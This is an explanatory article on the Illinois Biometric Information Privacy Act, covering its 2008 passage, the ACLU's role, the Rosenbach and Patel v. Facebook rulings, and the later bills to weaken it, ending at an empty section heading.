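# The ACLU's defense of the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act

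## What the law requires and how the ACLU helped write it

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) is a 2008 state law that regulates how private companies collect, keep and share fingerprints, face scans and other body measurements that identify a person. Companies must get a person's written consent before collecting this data, and people can sue companies that don't. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a national nonprofit that litigates and lobbies on civil liberties, says it drafted the law with its Illinois affiliate. Both have since defended it in court by filing amicus briefs, which are arguments from someone who is not a party to the case. They have also opposed bills in the state legislature that would narrow the law.

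### Why fingerprints got a law of their own

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) opens with findings that a fingerprint, unlike a card number or social security number, cannot be replaced if stolen, so a person whose biometrics are compromised "has no recourse" and runs a higher risk of identity theft. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae the American Civil Liberties Union*, filed in July 2018, adds that people expose their faces, eyes and voices in public all day, so they cannot guard them the way they guard a password.

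The findings also concern commerce. Legislators noted that large companies were using Chicago and other places in the state to test finger-scan payments, and that many people were avoiding them. They wrote that most of the public was "weary" (presumably meaning wary) of biometrics tied to finances; the first draft had "opposed to". Together, the findings suggest that regulation was meant partly to reduce public distrust. The law does not ban fingerprint readers or face recognition.

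### Pay By Touch and a unanimous vote

Legislators became worried because of Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay by pressing a finger on a reader instead of using cash or a card. According to the law firm Drinker Biddle (2017), investors put $340 million into the company and millions of consumers signed up. By late 2007 the company and one of its founders, John Rogers, were involved in litigation that included bankruptcy, and the company shut down in March 2008.

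Senator Terry Link had filed his bill a few weeks earlier, on February 14. His draft of the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) named Pay By Touch in the findings, but the final text uses "finger-scan technologies" instead. By the time the bill reached the House floor on May 30, the shutdown had given its House sponsor, Kathleen Ryg, a concrete example. According to the Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2008), she called Pay By Touch the largest fingerprint scan system in Illinois and told members that a California bankruptcy court had recently approved the sale of its database. She said customers of Jewel-Osco, Shell and other chains were left "wondering what will become of their biometric and financial data."

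*Nervous System*, a retrospective article from the consultancy BRG, puts the database at about three million fingerprints and reports no evidence that anyone resold or misused them. The law therefore began with a well-founded fear rather than a documented injury, and its consent rules likewise apply before any harm has occurred.

Nobody voted against the bill. The Illinois General Assembly's bill history (2008) shows that it passed 58–0 in the Senate on April 16 and 113–0 in the House on May 30, and that the Senate accepted the House's changes 42–0 on July 10. The governor signed it on October 3, and it took effect the same day. Nobody debated it on the floor either. The Illinois Senate's *Senate Transcript* (2008) records Link telling his colleagues, "We have addressed all concerns of all parties," after which the presiding officer immediately called the vote.

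Littler, a law firm that represents employers, complained in a 2023 white paper that no legislator asked about the damages or what the law would cost Illinois employers. That is true of the floor proceedings, but it is weaker evidence of carelessness than it sounds, since the next bill the Senate took up, on Asian carp in the Illinois River, also passed 58–0 without discussion. Legislators did rework the text, adopting five amendments between March and May. They took public agencies out of the bill, replaced an open-ended definition, "any indelible personal physical characteristic" that can identify someone, with a closed list, and let employers make consent a condition of the job. They did not change the right to sue or the two damages figures, which are the same today as in Link's first draft.

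Ferrero (2025) notes in *Clarifying Biometric Privacy Rights* that the law attracted little media attention and that years passed before anyone sued under it.

### How good is the evidence that the ACLU wrote it?

The ACLU's role in the law is harder to document than the votes on it. In its 2018 brief to the Illinois Supreme Court, the ACLU said that it and its Illinois affiliate "drafted BIPA and were instrumental to its passage." The ACLU of Illinois later said in a press statement that it "wrote and lobbied for BIPA." Its fact sheet for lawmakers, *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)*, describes the 2008 law as "an initiative led by the ACLU of Illinois."

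All of these statements were made about a decade or more after the vote. The ACLU of Illinois' *SB 2400* (2008), a notice from the day of the signing, credits Link and Ryg as sponsors and mentions "minimal penalties" for negligent handling, but does not mention the drafting.

The floor transcripts don't settle the ACLU's role either. Neither Link nor Ryg mentioned the group when presenting the bill. Sponsors did sometimes credit outsiders. The day Ryg presented the bill, another House member introduced one as a request from the Illinois Community College Board. But Ryg's bill was unopposed, so she had little reason to say who supported it.

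The best outside check is an amicus brief that current and former legislators filed in the same case and the same week as the ACLU, *Motion of Bipartisan Group of Current and Former Members* (Biss, Castro, Martinez and colleagues, 2018). The 21 signers included Ryg and two of the bill's 2008 co-sponsors, Iris Martinez and Elaine Nekritz. They explained the law's purpose much as the ACLU did, but did not say who had drafted the law.

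The authorship claim therefore rests on the ACLU's own word. It is probably true, because the ACLU made it in a formal filing to the state's highest court, in a case where the bill's House sponsor was taking part and could easily have objected. The brief does make one historical error. It attributes Ryg's warning about Pay By Touch's customers to Representative Joseph Lyons, who was presiding over the House at the time.

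### The five duties

The law protects two kinds of data. A "biometric identifier" is a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. "Biometric information" is any information based on such an identifier and used to identify someone, however a company converts or stores it. A company therefore cannot avoid the law by turning a fingerprint into a string of numbers and keeping only the numbers.

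Section 15(a) requires a company that holds biometric data to publish a written policy with a retention schedule and rules for permanent destruction. The company must destroy the data once the original purpose is satisfied or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. It must also follow its own policy unless a court's warrant or subpoena requires otherwise.

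Section 15(b) is the consent rule, and it is central to most of what later happened in the courts and the legislature. Before a company collects biometric data, it must tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data, for what specific purpose, and how long it will keep and use it. It must then obtain a "written release", meaning informed written consent, which since 2024 can be given by electronic signature. In employment, a release that the worker signs as a condition of the job also counts, so an employer may require a fingerprint time clock if it gives the notice and gets the signature.

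Section 15(c) bars companies from selling, leasing, trading or otherwise profiting from a person's biometric data. It is the strictest of the five duties because it has no exception for consent. A company may collect a customer's fingerprint with her consent, but it may not sell the fingerprint even if she agrees.

Passing the data on without profiting from it falls under 15(d), which allows disclosure in four situations:

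- the person consents;
- the disclosure completes a financial transaction that the person asked for or authorized;
- state or federal law or a municipal ordinance requires it;
- a valid warrant or subpoena requires it.

The last provision, 15(e), covers security. A company must protect biometric data with the reasonable standard of care in its industry, and at least as well as it protects its other sensitive records, such as account numbers and PINs. The second requirement guards against lax practices across an industry, but only if the company protects its other sensitive records well.

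### Who is exempt

The law's biggest exemption is for government. The law applies only to a "private entity", a term defined to exclude state and local agencies and the courts. Link's first draft had covered public agencies, with exceptions for criminal investigations. When legislators removed public agencies from the bill, they instead set up a study committee to review government practice and recommend improvements by January 2009. Contractors, subcontractors and agents of a state agency or local government are also exempt while working for that agency or government.

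The law exempts banks and other financial institutions covered by the privacy title of the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. It also exempts information that a health care provider captures from a patient, as well as X-rays and other medical images. Photographs, signatures and plain physical descriptions do not count as biometric identifiers.

Companies have complained that the law's exemptions are arbitrary. Biometric Update's *Biometric privacy suit defendant argues BIPA exemptions make law unconstitutional* describes a challenge by the grocery chain Jewel-Osco, which pharmacists had sued over a fingerprint system for pharmacy computers. Jewel-Osco argued that the law was unconstitutional because it held private employers to a standard that did not apply to government, its contractors or financial institutions. The complaint has some merit, whether or not the law is constitutional,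 because a fingerprint is just as permanent in a city's database as in a grocer's.

### Who enforces it

Section 20 gives "any person aggrieved by a violation" the right to sue in a state circuit court or to add the claim to a suit in federal court. The Illinois Supreme Court settled the meaning of that phrase in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*. This right, called a private right of action, lets an individual go to court without waiting for a government agency to act.

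A plaintiff who wins can recover, for each violation, $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or her actual losses if they are higher. She can collect these fixed sums, called "liquidated damages", without proving how much she lost. Biss and colleagues explained that legislators chose fixed sums because harm to privacy is hard to measure and because the prospect of a fixed payment gives people a reason to sue. The court can also make the company pay reasonable attorneys' fees and litigation costs, and can issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it.

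Section 20 gives the state no role in enforcement. The ACLU pointed out in 2018 that no provision authorizes the Illinois attorney general to enforce the law, and the 2024 amendment did not add one. Enforcement therefore depends almost entirely on private suits, and a bill that took away the right to sue would leave the five duties in place with hardly anyone to enforce them. The ACLU has itself brought such a suit against the face recognition company Clearview AI, which the ACLU of Illinois accused of capturing millions of Illinoisans' faceprints without consent.

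### One customer at a gym

Suppose a woman named Dana joins a private gym in Chicago. At the clerk's request, she presses her finger on a reader so that she can open the turnstile. Nobody gives her anything to read or sign. The gym has no published policy on fingerprints, and it sends a digital template of her fingerprint to the software company that runs its entry system.

The gym broke 15(b) by taking Dana's fingerprint without written notice or a release. It did so even though she pressed the reader willingly, because the law requires informed consent in writing. The gym also broke 15(a) by having no public policy, and 15(d) by sending the template to the software company, because Dana never agreed to that and none of the other three situations applies. It does not appear to have broken 15(c), since it made no money from her data. Dana doesn't yet have the facts to tell whether the gym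 broke 15(e). It did if it encrypts members' card numbers but leaves the fingerprint templates on an open computer at the front desk.

If a court found the gym negligent on all three clear breaches and counted each as a separate violation, Dana's liquidated damages would be $3,000. If the gym had known about the law and ignored it, they would be $15,000. She could also ask for attorneys' fees and an order requiring the gym to delete the template. Her daily visits would not increase the award, because since 2024 repeated scans of the same finger by the same method have counted as one violation of the consent rule.

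If Dana had joined a fitness center run by the city, she would have no claim under BIPA, even if the center used the same reader and the desk staff also told her nothing about it.

The larger risk for the private gym is that everyone else who uses the turnstile could sue too. A company that fails to get one customer's release has usually failed to get any, so these cases tend to suit class actions, in which one plaintiff sues on behalf of many. If 2,000 members were in Dana's position, the missing releases alone would expose the gym to $2 million in damages at the rate for negligent violations.

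## The court briefs: must a person show harm beyond the violation itself?

BIPA gives the right to sue to "any person aggrieved by a violation" but does not define "aggrieved". Companies argued that the word covered only people who had suffered some further harm, such as identity theft. The ACLU argued that taking someone's biometric data without notice and consent was harm enough. It filed amicus briefs on the point in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, in Illinois's highest court, and *Patel v. Facebook*, in a federal appeals court in California.

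### A thumbprint for a season pass

In May or June 2014, 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach went on a school trip to Six Flags Great America, an amusement park in Gurnee, Illinois. His mother, Stacy, had bought him a season pass online, but he had to finish signing up at the park. He scanned his thumb at a security checkpoint and then picked up a card in another building. The card and his thumbprint together would let him in on later visits. When he got home, his mother asked for the paperwork, and he told her there wasn't any because the park did "it all by fingerprint now." The Illinois Supreme Court's *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp.* (2019) takes these facts from the complaint.

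Six Flags had not told either of them in writing why it was collecting the print or how long it would keep it. Alexander never went back, but the park kept his data.

His mother sued on his behalf and for everyone else in his position. She did not allege that anyone had stolen or misused the print. Six Flags did not contest the violations for purposes of the appeal, so the only question left was whether the violations alone gave Alexander a right to sue.

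The trial judge let the BIPA claims go ahead. In December 2017 an Illinois appellate court disagreed, holding that a person who alleges "only a technical violation" is not aggrieved and cannot get damages or an injunction. The person had to allege some harm, though it did not have to be financial.

### The ACLU's four steps

In July 2018 the ACLU, its Illinois affiliate and five other groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked the Illinois Supreme Court to reverse that ruling.

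The groups began by describing how far biometric scanning had spread since 2008 and how easily companies could now do it in secret. Researchers could scan an iris from 12 meters away. Amazon was selling software that could search tens of millions of faces, and it charged one cent a month to store 1,000 face scans. When the ACLU surveyed the top 20 American retailers, 18 refused to say whether they scanned customers' faces. The groups argued that without a legal duty to give notice, people would often have no way of knowing that a company had scanned them. This argument fit the Six Flags case poorly, since Alexander knew he was putting his thumb on a scanner. But he didn't know what the park would do with the print, and BIPA requires companies to explain that too.

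The groups then argued that American privacy law is based on notice. They cited a 1973 federal advisory committee, which wrote that nobody should keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret. They also cited the Video Privacy Protection Act, which Congress passed after a video store gave a reporter Judge Robert Bork's rental records. Under that law, a store generally needs a customer's written consent before disclosing what she rented.

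The groups argued from BIPA's wording that notice and consent were rights in themselves, because a person cannot give informed consent to something nobody has explained to her. They said a company that skipped these steps had already taken away the person's control over her data, even if it never lost or misused the data. They quoted James Donato, the federal trial judge in the Facebook case, who had written that when a company ignores these steps, the right to biometric privacy "vanishes into thin air."

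Finally, the groups noted that BIPA relies on private suits for enforcement and offers fixed damages. They took this as evidence that legislators wanted people to sue even without measurable losses.

### The business side

The Internet Association (2018), a trade group whose members included Facebook and Google, answered the ACLU directly, pointing out in a footnote that the ACLU had never defined "aggrieved". The criticism was fair, since the appeal depended on what that word meant.

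The association read "aggrieved by a violation" as requiring both a violation and an injury that the violation caused. It argued that legislators could have left out "aggrieved" if they had wanted every violation to count. The Illinois Human Rights Act defines an "aggrieved party" as someone injured by a civil rights violation, and the association listed ten state high courts that had read the word similarly. In the closest case, from New Jersey in 2018, customers had sued furniture companies over contracts that did not mention the right to a refund for late delivery. The court held that customers who had suffered no harm from the omission were not "aggrieved".

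The association also drew the opposite conclusion from the ACLU's point about enforcement, arguing that if legislators had left the attorney general out of enforcement, perhaps they wanted fewer suits. It noted that an Illinois law on students' biometric data gives nobody a right to sue. Under the association's reading of BIPA, people could still sue if they had suffered serious emotional harm or faced a real risk of identity theft. But people can't be distressed by a scan they don't know about, and someone whose fingerprint is stolen may never learn which company lost it.

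The Illinois Chamber of Commerce (2018) wrote mostly about the consequences of a ruling for Rosenbach, which it warned would "open the floodgates" to potentially thousands more class actions. It counted about 110 BIPA class actions since 2015, against defendants including Facebook and Google, but also day care centers, hospitals, a liquor store chain and a condominium association.

To show how large damages could be, the Chamber imagined a business whose workers scan a finger at a time clock four times a day, five days a week, 50 weeks a year. Over five years, each worker would make 5,000 scans. At $1,000 a scan, the business would owe $5 million per worker, or $100 million for a staff of 20.

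The Chamber disputed the theory that every scan is a separate violation. By its own figures, a business with 1,000 workers would owe $5 billion if every scan counted, but $1 million if each worker counted once. The largest totals therefore depended on how violations are counted, a question that was not at issue in *Rosenbach* and that legislators addressed in 2024.

### The Illinois Supreme Court sides with Rosenbach

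On January 25, 2019, all seven justices ruled that a person can sue over a violation of BIPA without alleging any further injury.

Most of the reasoning is about the meaning of "aggrieved". The justices wrote that legislators make it clear when they want to require actual damage, as they did in the state's consumer fraud law. The AIDS Confidentiality Act, by contrast, lets any person "aggrieved" by a violation sue, and an Illinois court had held that such a person need not prove actual damages. The justices called this comparison instructive but not decisive. They relied more on *Glos v. People*, a 1913 case in which their court had said that being aggrieved means having "a substantial grievance; a denial of some personal or property right." Illinois courts had repeated that definition for decades, so the justices presumed that legislators knew it in 2008. Merriam-Webster's and Black's Law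 Dictionary gave similar definitions.

BIPA gives people a right to control their biometric data, so a company that ignores its duties under the law denies them that right. The Illinois Supreme Court therefore wrote that "no additional consequences need be pleaded or proved." It also rejected the label "technical" for such a violation, writing that "the injury is real and significant."

The justices saw the threat of heavy liability as part of the law's design, because it gave companies "the strongest possible incentive" to comply before anything went wrong. They added that compliance "should not be difficult". They did not discuss the Chamber's figures.

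The court also left some of the Internet Association's better arguments unanswered. Its opinion does not mention the Human Rights Act or the New Jersey case. The association had also argued that *Glos* was a poor guide, because it concerned who could challenge a foreclosure ruling, and the woman who brought that challenge lost. Even so, the court had the better reading. "Aggrieved" can ordinarily describe a person who has been denied her legal rights, and the word is not redundant on that reading, because it limits suits to people whose own data the company mishandled.

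The decision did not require Six Flags to pay anything. It sent the case back to the trial court.

### Did the ACLU persuade the justices?

Much of the ACLU's argument reappears in the opinion. The justices agreed that a compromised fingerprint cannot be replaced, that notice and consent are real rights, and that private suits are the only means of enforcement. They also used the "thin air" line. But they mentioned the ACLU only in a list of groups they had allowed to file briefs, and they cited none of those briefs in their reasoning.

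The justices could also have found each of these points elsewhere. The point that fingerprints cannot be replaced is in BIPA's own findings, and they cited Donato's ruling directly. Rosenbach's lawyers had argued that only private suits could enforce the law, and the Internet Association acknowledged that argument in its reply. The lawyers had also cited *Glos*, which the ACLU's brief never mentions. The opinion omits the ACLU's most distinctive material, such as Amazon's prices and the silent retailers. The brief may have made the justices more comfortable with their conclusion, but nothing in the opinion shows that it did.

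### Facebook's face templates

In 2010 Facebook launched Tag Suggestions, a feature that recognized users' friends in uploaded photos and suggested their names. *Patel v. Facebook*, a case summary from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, explains how it worked. The software found a face in a photo and adjusted it for size and angle. It then converted the face into a string of numbers, called a face signature, and compared that with stored face templates. Facebook calculated each user's template from other photos in which people had tagged that user. If the signature was close enough to a template, Facebook suggested that user's name. By Facebook's account, the software could match about 67% of the faces it detected in 2014.

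Three Illinois users sued Facebook, saying it had made and stored their face templates without a written release or a proper retention schedule. Their cases ended up before Judge James Donato in federal court in California. Unlike the Illinois courts, a federal court had to ask whether the users had suffered a concrete injury, which the Constitution requires for a federal lawsuit.

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to cases in which the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury, a requirement known as standing. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the US Supreme Court held that a legislature cannot always meet this requirement just by giving people a right to sue. The injury can be intangible, but it must be real. The Court gave the example of a company reporting someone's zip code incorrectly, which would probably cause no harm. Facebook's users could therefore be "aggrieved"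 under Illinois law and still lack standing in federal court.

Facebook argued that the federal court had no power to hear the dispute. This was slightly awkward, because Facebook itself had moved one of the three original suits there from an Illinois state court.

### What the ACLU added in the Facebook case

*Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2018), which the ACLU filed in December with a similar coalition, reuses much of the *Rosenbach* brief. It has no section on Article III or on whether BIPA reaches conduct outside Illinois. The coalition mostly argued that the users were "aggrieved" under state law, and came closest to the constitutional question when it quoted Donato's finding of a concrete injury.

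The coalition's main new argument was about photographs, which BIPA does not count as biometric identifiers. The coalition said that this exclusion covers the photo itself but not a scan of face geometry made from it. Otherwise, a company could avoid the law by photographing each customer and then scanning the picture. The coalition also rejected the idea that the person must be present for the scan. If presence were required, it argued, BIPA would not protect someone whose inked fingerprint a company scanned from a card.

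On its *Patel v. Facebook, Inc* page, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce summarizes its objections to the class action as "no actual injury and an expansive geographic scope."

### The Ninth Circuit's two-step test

On August 8, 2019, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for the users in *Patel v. Facebook, Inc.* The panel asked whether legislators wrote the law to protect a concrete interest and not merely a procedure, and if so, whether this particular violation harmed that interest or created a material risk of harm.

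Two earlier cases show how the test works. A man who received unwanted marketing texts had standing, because the texts disturbed the privacy the law protected. A man whose parking receipt showed his credit card's full expiration date did not, because nobody else had seen the receipt.

On the first question, Judge Sandra Ikuta wrote that people had long been able to sue over invasions of privacy, and that making a template of someone's face was a serious invasion. With a template, Facebook could pick a person out of the hundreds of millions of photos that users uploaded each day and work out where that person had been and with whom. Ikuta also relied on the Illinois legislature's judgment, as explained in *Rosenbach*.

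The answer to the second question followed almost directly from the answer to the first. If BIPA protects people from having their biometric data collected without consent, then collecting it without consent always harms the protected interest. The second question is therefore the weakest filter in the test, since practically every violation of the consent rule will pass. But the same is true of trespass and other old wrongs, where the intrusion is itself the injury.

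Facebook also argued that any violation had happened outside Illinois. Its headquarters were in California, and none of its six American data centers was in Illinois. Illinois statutes generally apply only to events that occur "primarily and substantially" within the state, so Facebook said the court would need a separate mini-trial for each user.

The panel disagreed. It thought legislators had probably meant to protect people in Illinois even when some of the activity happened elsewhere. It left open where the violation took place, holding only that a court could answer that question for the whole class at once and that Donato could break up the class later if this proved wrong. It also found that the prospect of enormous damages did not rule out a class action, because nothing in BIPA's text or history suggested that legislators wanted to cap them.

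The ACLU's influence is even less visible here than in *Rosenbach*. The opinion lists the coalition's lawyers but does not cite their brief. *Rosenbach* had already settled the meaning of "aggrieved", and the panel dealt with Facebook's argument on that point in a footnote. It did not rule on the photograph question. EPIC also filed a brief. According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Leaves in Place Case that Allows Users to Sue Facebook* (2019), its position was that violating a privacy law is enough to let users sue, which is closer to the question the panel had to decide.

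Donato wrote the "thin air" line in February 2018. The ACLU quoted it to the Illinois Supreme Court, which adopted it in *Rosenbach*. The Ninth Circuit then quoted it from *Rosenbach* while reviewing Donato's own case.

### The objections and the settlement

Critics said the ruling would let lawyers force settlements over harmless mistakes. In the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges En Banc Ninth Circuit to Decertify Multi-Billion-Dollar Privacy Class Action* (2019), the group's litigation chief, Cory Andrews, objected that a class that didn't have to show actual harm could extract a settlement "untethered from the merits." The foundation wanted a larger panel to rehear the case, but the Ninth Circuit refused in October 2019, and none of its judges asked for a vote.

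Facebook then asked the US Supreme Court whether a plaintiff must show a "personal, real-world injury" from the violation. Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Facebook’s Article III Argument; Biometric Lawsuit Will Proceed* (2019), a law firm's note to clients, had suggested the justices might be interested because federal appeals courts now disagreed about standing under BIPA.

The think tank TechFreedom supported Facebook's request. It warned that damages could reach "literally trillions of dollars" if courts counted every photo as a violation, and that startups would suffer most. It did not dispute that state courts could hear such cases. A victory for Facebook on standing would have closed the federal courts to these users, but they could still have sued in Illinois state courts, where *Rosenbach* was binding. But TechFreedom argued that class actions are much easier to bring under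 federal rules than under Illinois law.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2020, which left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place without endorsing it. Facebook agreed that month to settle for $550 million, then raised the sum to $650 million after Donato questioned whether the first amount was enough. He approved the settlement in 2021, so no court ever held a trial on whether Tag Suggestions had broken the law.

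### What later rulings changed

*Rosenbach* is still the law in Illinois, although business groups responded by asking the legislature for changes. *Patel* is less secure as precedent.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court heard a case against a credit bureau that had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The bureau had sent reports on only 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the other 6,332 could not sue for damages over their credit files, because a risk of future harm alone was not enough.

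This weakens the part of the Ninth Circuit's test that accepts a "material risk" of harm, at least in suits for damages. It also makes Ikuta's remarks about what someone might later do with a template less useful to plaintiffs. Her main holding, that making a template without consent was itself an invasion of privacy, is safer because *TransUnion* lists intrusion on a person's privacy among the intangible harms that can count as concrete. *TransUnion* does not affect *Rosenbach*, because Article III does not bind state courts.

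The Ninth Circuit narrowed BIPA in a different way in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024). Clayton Zellmer did not use Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photos of him. To check whether he matched any user, Facebook's software had to turn his face into a signature, and Zellmer said this required his consent. The court ruled for Meta, Facebook's parent company. It held that BIPA covers only data that can identify a person, and that these face signatures could not identify anyone.

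In its *Patel* brief, the ACLU said that BIPA's phrase about scans of face geometry "contains no qualifications or limitations." The court in *Zellmer* later read a limitation into it. A Facebook user with a stored template could still rely on *Patel*, but a stranger in the background of the same photo would have to show that the software's record of her face could be used to identify her.

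## The bills to weaken the law and the ACLU's case against them

Attempts to narrow BIPA in the legislature began several years before *Rosenbach*. House Bill 559, in 2021, got furthest of the bills that failed. It would have abolished the fixed damages and given companies 30 days to correct a violation before anyone could sue (a "right to cure"). The ACLU of Illinois said the bill would remove any real need to comply.

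### The attempts of 2016 and 2018

In introducing two of its co-signers, the ACLU's *Rosenbach* brief mentions efforts to weaken the law but names no bill. *Motion of Bipartisan Group of Current and Former Members*, the legislators' brief from the same week, identifies two amendments, one to House Bill 6074 in 2016 and one to Senate Bill 3053 in 2018.

Terry Link, who had sponsored BIPA in the Senate, filed the first of these on May 26, 2016, to replace the text of an unrelated bill. BIPA already excluded photographs, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 6074* (2016) specified "physical or digital photographs", excluded any information derived from them, and defined a scan as an "in-person process". Facebook's software worked on uploaded photos, so it would have fallen outside the law. The amendment also described these changes as "declarative of existing law", which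 could have helped Facebook in its pending lawsuit.

It is unclear who wanted the amendment. *Push to Weaken Face Recognition Law Falls Short, For Now* (Roberts, 2016) reports that Chris Dore, whose law firm was suing Facebook, said Facebook and Google were behind it. Dore told Fortune (2016) that his evidence was only circumstantial. Facebook would neither confirm nor deny helping to draft the text, though it thanked Link for trying to clarify the law. Link later said he could not remember who had asked him for the amendment, but that it wasn't Facebook.

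Link dropped the amendment within a day, according to *House Bill 6074 Senate Amendment 1 (biometric privacy)* (2016), a letter from the Electronic Frontier Foundation thanking him. The Daily Herald's *State senator sought to weaken biometric privacy protections he had championed* lists the ACLU of Illinois among the groups that wrote to him opposing any change. Link told the paper he gave up because the idea lacked support in the legislature.

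The 2018 bill began with a nursing home in Senator Bill Cunningham's district. Cunningham told the political blogger Rich Miller that the home had switched to fingerprint time clocks without knowing it had to notify its workers. In *Biometrics bill faces tough hurdles*, Miller (2018) put the home's penalty at $800,000 a day for 200 employees. He counted every scan as a violation, as the Illinois Chamber did in its *Rosenbach* brief.

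Cunningham's bill would have reached well beyond nursing homes. According to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of SB 3053* (2018), it would have exempted any company that met one of three conditions. One condition was protecting biometric data as carefully as other sensitive records, which BIPA already required, so a company that met this existing requirement could have stopped asking for consent.

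Lobbyists for Google and the Illinois Chamber of Commerce then helped produce a longer version, according to a news report quoted in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2018). The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 3053* (2018) required companies to meet all of its conditions for an exemption, including a ban on selling the data. But it exempted data used for "identification, or authentication purposes", which account for most of companies' uses of fingerprints. It also excluded data generated from photographs and let companies skip consent if they kept the data for no more than 24 hours.

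EFF's *S.B. 3053 (reduction of biometric privacy)* (2018) warned that businesses could collect and profit from people's biometrics without their knowledge. In World Privacy Forum's *Opposition to 6 April 2018 Amendment to Bill 3053* (2018), consumer, privacy and domestic violence groups jointly opposed the bill. There is no known ACLU statement on the bill from that spring. The committee postponed the bill twice and never voted on it. The legislators' brief said the General Assembly had "always rejected" such proposals, which overstates the record, since neither amendment reached a floor vote.

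### What House Bill 559 would have changed

After *Rosenbach*, more legislators took up the issue of changing BIPA. The Chicagoland Chamber of Commerce counted 11 bills to change the law in the 2021 session, including at least one from each party in each chamber. Jim Durkin, the House Republican leader, sponsored HB 559 and HB 560. They contained the same proposed changes to BIPA's definitions and consent rules but differed on enforcement.

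The Illinois General Assembly bill HB 559, *An Act concerning civil law*, required a person to write to the company 30 days before suing and say which provisions it had broken. If the company cured the violation and promised in writing not to repeat it, nobody could sue for statutory damages, alone or as a class. If it broke the promise, the person could sue over the breach and any later violation. The bill did not define a cure. Although a company can publish a missing policy late, it cannot get informed consent for a scan it has already made.

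The person also had to sue within one year. Many courts were then allowing five, although an appeal on the point was pending.

The change to damages was more drastic. A person could have recovered only actual losses for a negligent violation, and at most twice those losses for a willful one. A worker who lost $200 through a willful violation could have collected up to $400, while one who could not prove a loss would have collected nothing, however deliberate the violation. People could still have sued without showing harm beyond the violation itself, as *Rosenbach* allowed, but they could have won only an injunction and their legal costs.

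HB 559 also narrowed the definition of biometric information by excluding data that "cannot be used to recreate the original biometric identifier". *Illinois Legislature Considers a Bill Designed to Slow the Flood*, by Appenteng and Gray, two lawyers at the employers' firm Littler, defended this clause by arguing that most time clocks keep only a mathematical template, from which nobody can rebuild the fingerprint. Storing only a template reduces the danger from theft, but the template still identifies the worker, because the time clock uses it to recognize her every morning.

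The bill added an exemption for employers whose union contracts set different biometric policies. The exemption was carelessly worded. It said that BIPA would not apply to a company whose employees had such a contract, but didn't limit this to the company's handling of those employees' data. Read literally, it would have let a unionized supermarket scan its customers' faces without consent.

Other changes were milder. Companies could get consent electronically and could show their retention policy only to the people whose data they collected. The bill also corrected "weary" to "wary" in the findings.

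### Agencies in place of private suits

The Illinois General Assembly's *HB0560* (2021) deleted the right to sue altogether, so it had no cure period. Instead of suing, workers could complain to the state Department of Labor about data that an employer had collected for employment, human resources, fraud prevention or security. The attorney general and local prosecutors, called State's Attorneys, would handle everything else under the state's consumer fraud law. Complaints and enforcement actions had to come within a year of the violation.

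The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0056* (2021), one of the milder bills, proposed a 30-day cure period and a one-year limit. Its *HB1764* (2021) went further. It would have made the attorney general the only enforcer, required "actual harm", and exempted employers that used biometrics for time clocks, security or human resources.

*Biometric Proposals May Provide Relief To Employers And Courts* (2021), an article by the law firm Holland & Knight, mixes up Durkin's two bills by attributing HB 560's agency enforcement to HB 559.

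### The hearing and the missed deadline

The House Judiciary–Civil Committee heard HB 559 on March 9, 2021. Durkin said BIPA had created a "cottage industry" for a small group of class action lawyers, and he called the cure period a fair balance between employers and privacy.

Business groups had figures to support the complaint about volume. Lewis Brisbois' *Illinois Lawmakers Propose Amending State's Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2021) put the total at over 850 class actions in Illinois. Holland & Knight's counts add up to a similar 862 cases in the state and federal courts there. Filings in Illinois state courts rose from 74 in 2018 to 286 in 2019, the year of *Rosenbach*, then fell to 95 in 2020. Filings in the federal courts in Illinois rose from 79 in 2019 to 136 in 2020. Clark Kaericher of the Illinois Chamber told the committee that the total was 1,076 in two years, considerably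 more than either law firm found.

Most of these suits did not depend on any loss. Appenteng and Gray wrote that employers had "almost universally" settled, paying millions of dollars to workers who had not shown harm. Barbic's *Lawmakers revisit data collection privacy laws* listed the Salvation Army, nursing homes and hospitals among the defendants. Kaericher said most defendants were small companies and the damages could bankrupt any of them.

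Supporters also argued that fear of liability kept new technology out of Illinois, and in at least one case it did. Nest, a company owned by Google's parent, sold a doorbell that recognized visitors' faces but did not offer that feature in the state. A doorbell probably could not get written consent from every visitor, so customers who wanted the feature had to go without it, though this also spared visitors a face scan they hadn't agreed to.

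Sapna Khatri of the ACLU of Illinois answered that "BIPA is working precisely as it was intended." She saw the suits as people using the right that legislators had given them. Before the hearing, the ACLU of Illinois had called the two bills "dream legislation for companies that exist to collect and monetize our information." It also said the bills would eliminate any protections for employees. That was an overstatement, because HB 559 would still have required most employers to give notice and get consent before taking a worker's fingerprint, though breaking that rule would have cost them much less.

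Neither side offered much data on the law's effects. The Chamber did not show how many defendants were small or whether a BIPA suit had closed any business, and the ACLU did not show that suits had led more companies to ask for consent. A rise in filings fits both accounts, since it could mean that companies were ignoring people's rights or that lawyers had found an easy way to make money from missing paperwork.

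The committee approved HB 559 by 10 votes to 5, with one member voting present. All five opponents were Democrats, and most of the support came from Republicans. No earlier bill to amend BIPA had made it out of committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 559* records a second reading on April 14 but no third reading, when the House votes on passage. The bill went back to the Rules Committee on April 23, the deadline, and stayed there until the session ended in January 2023.

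### The ACLU's seven threats

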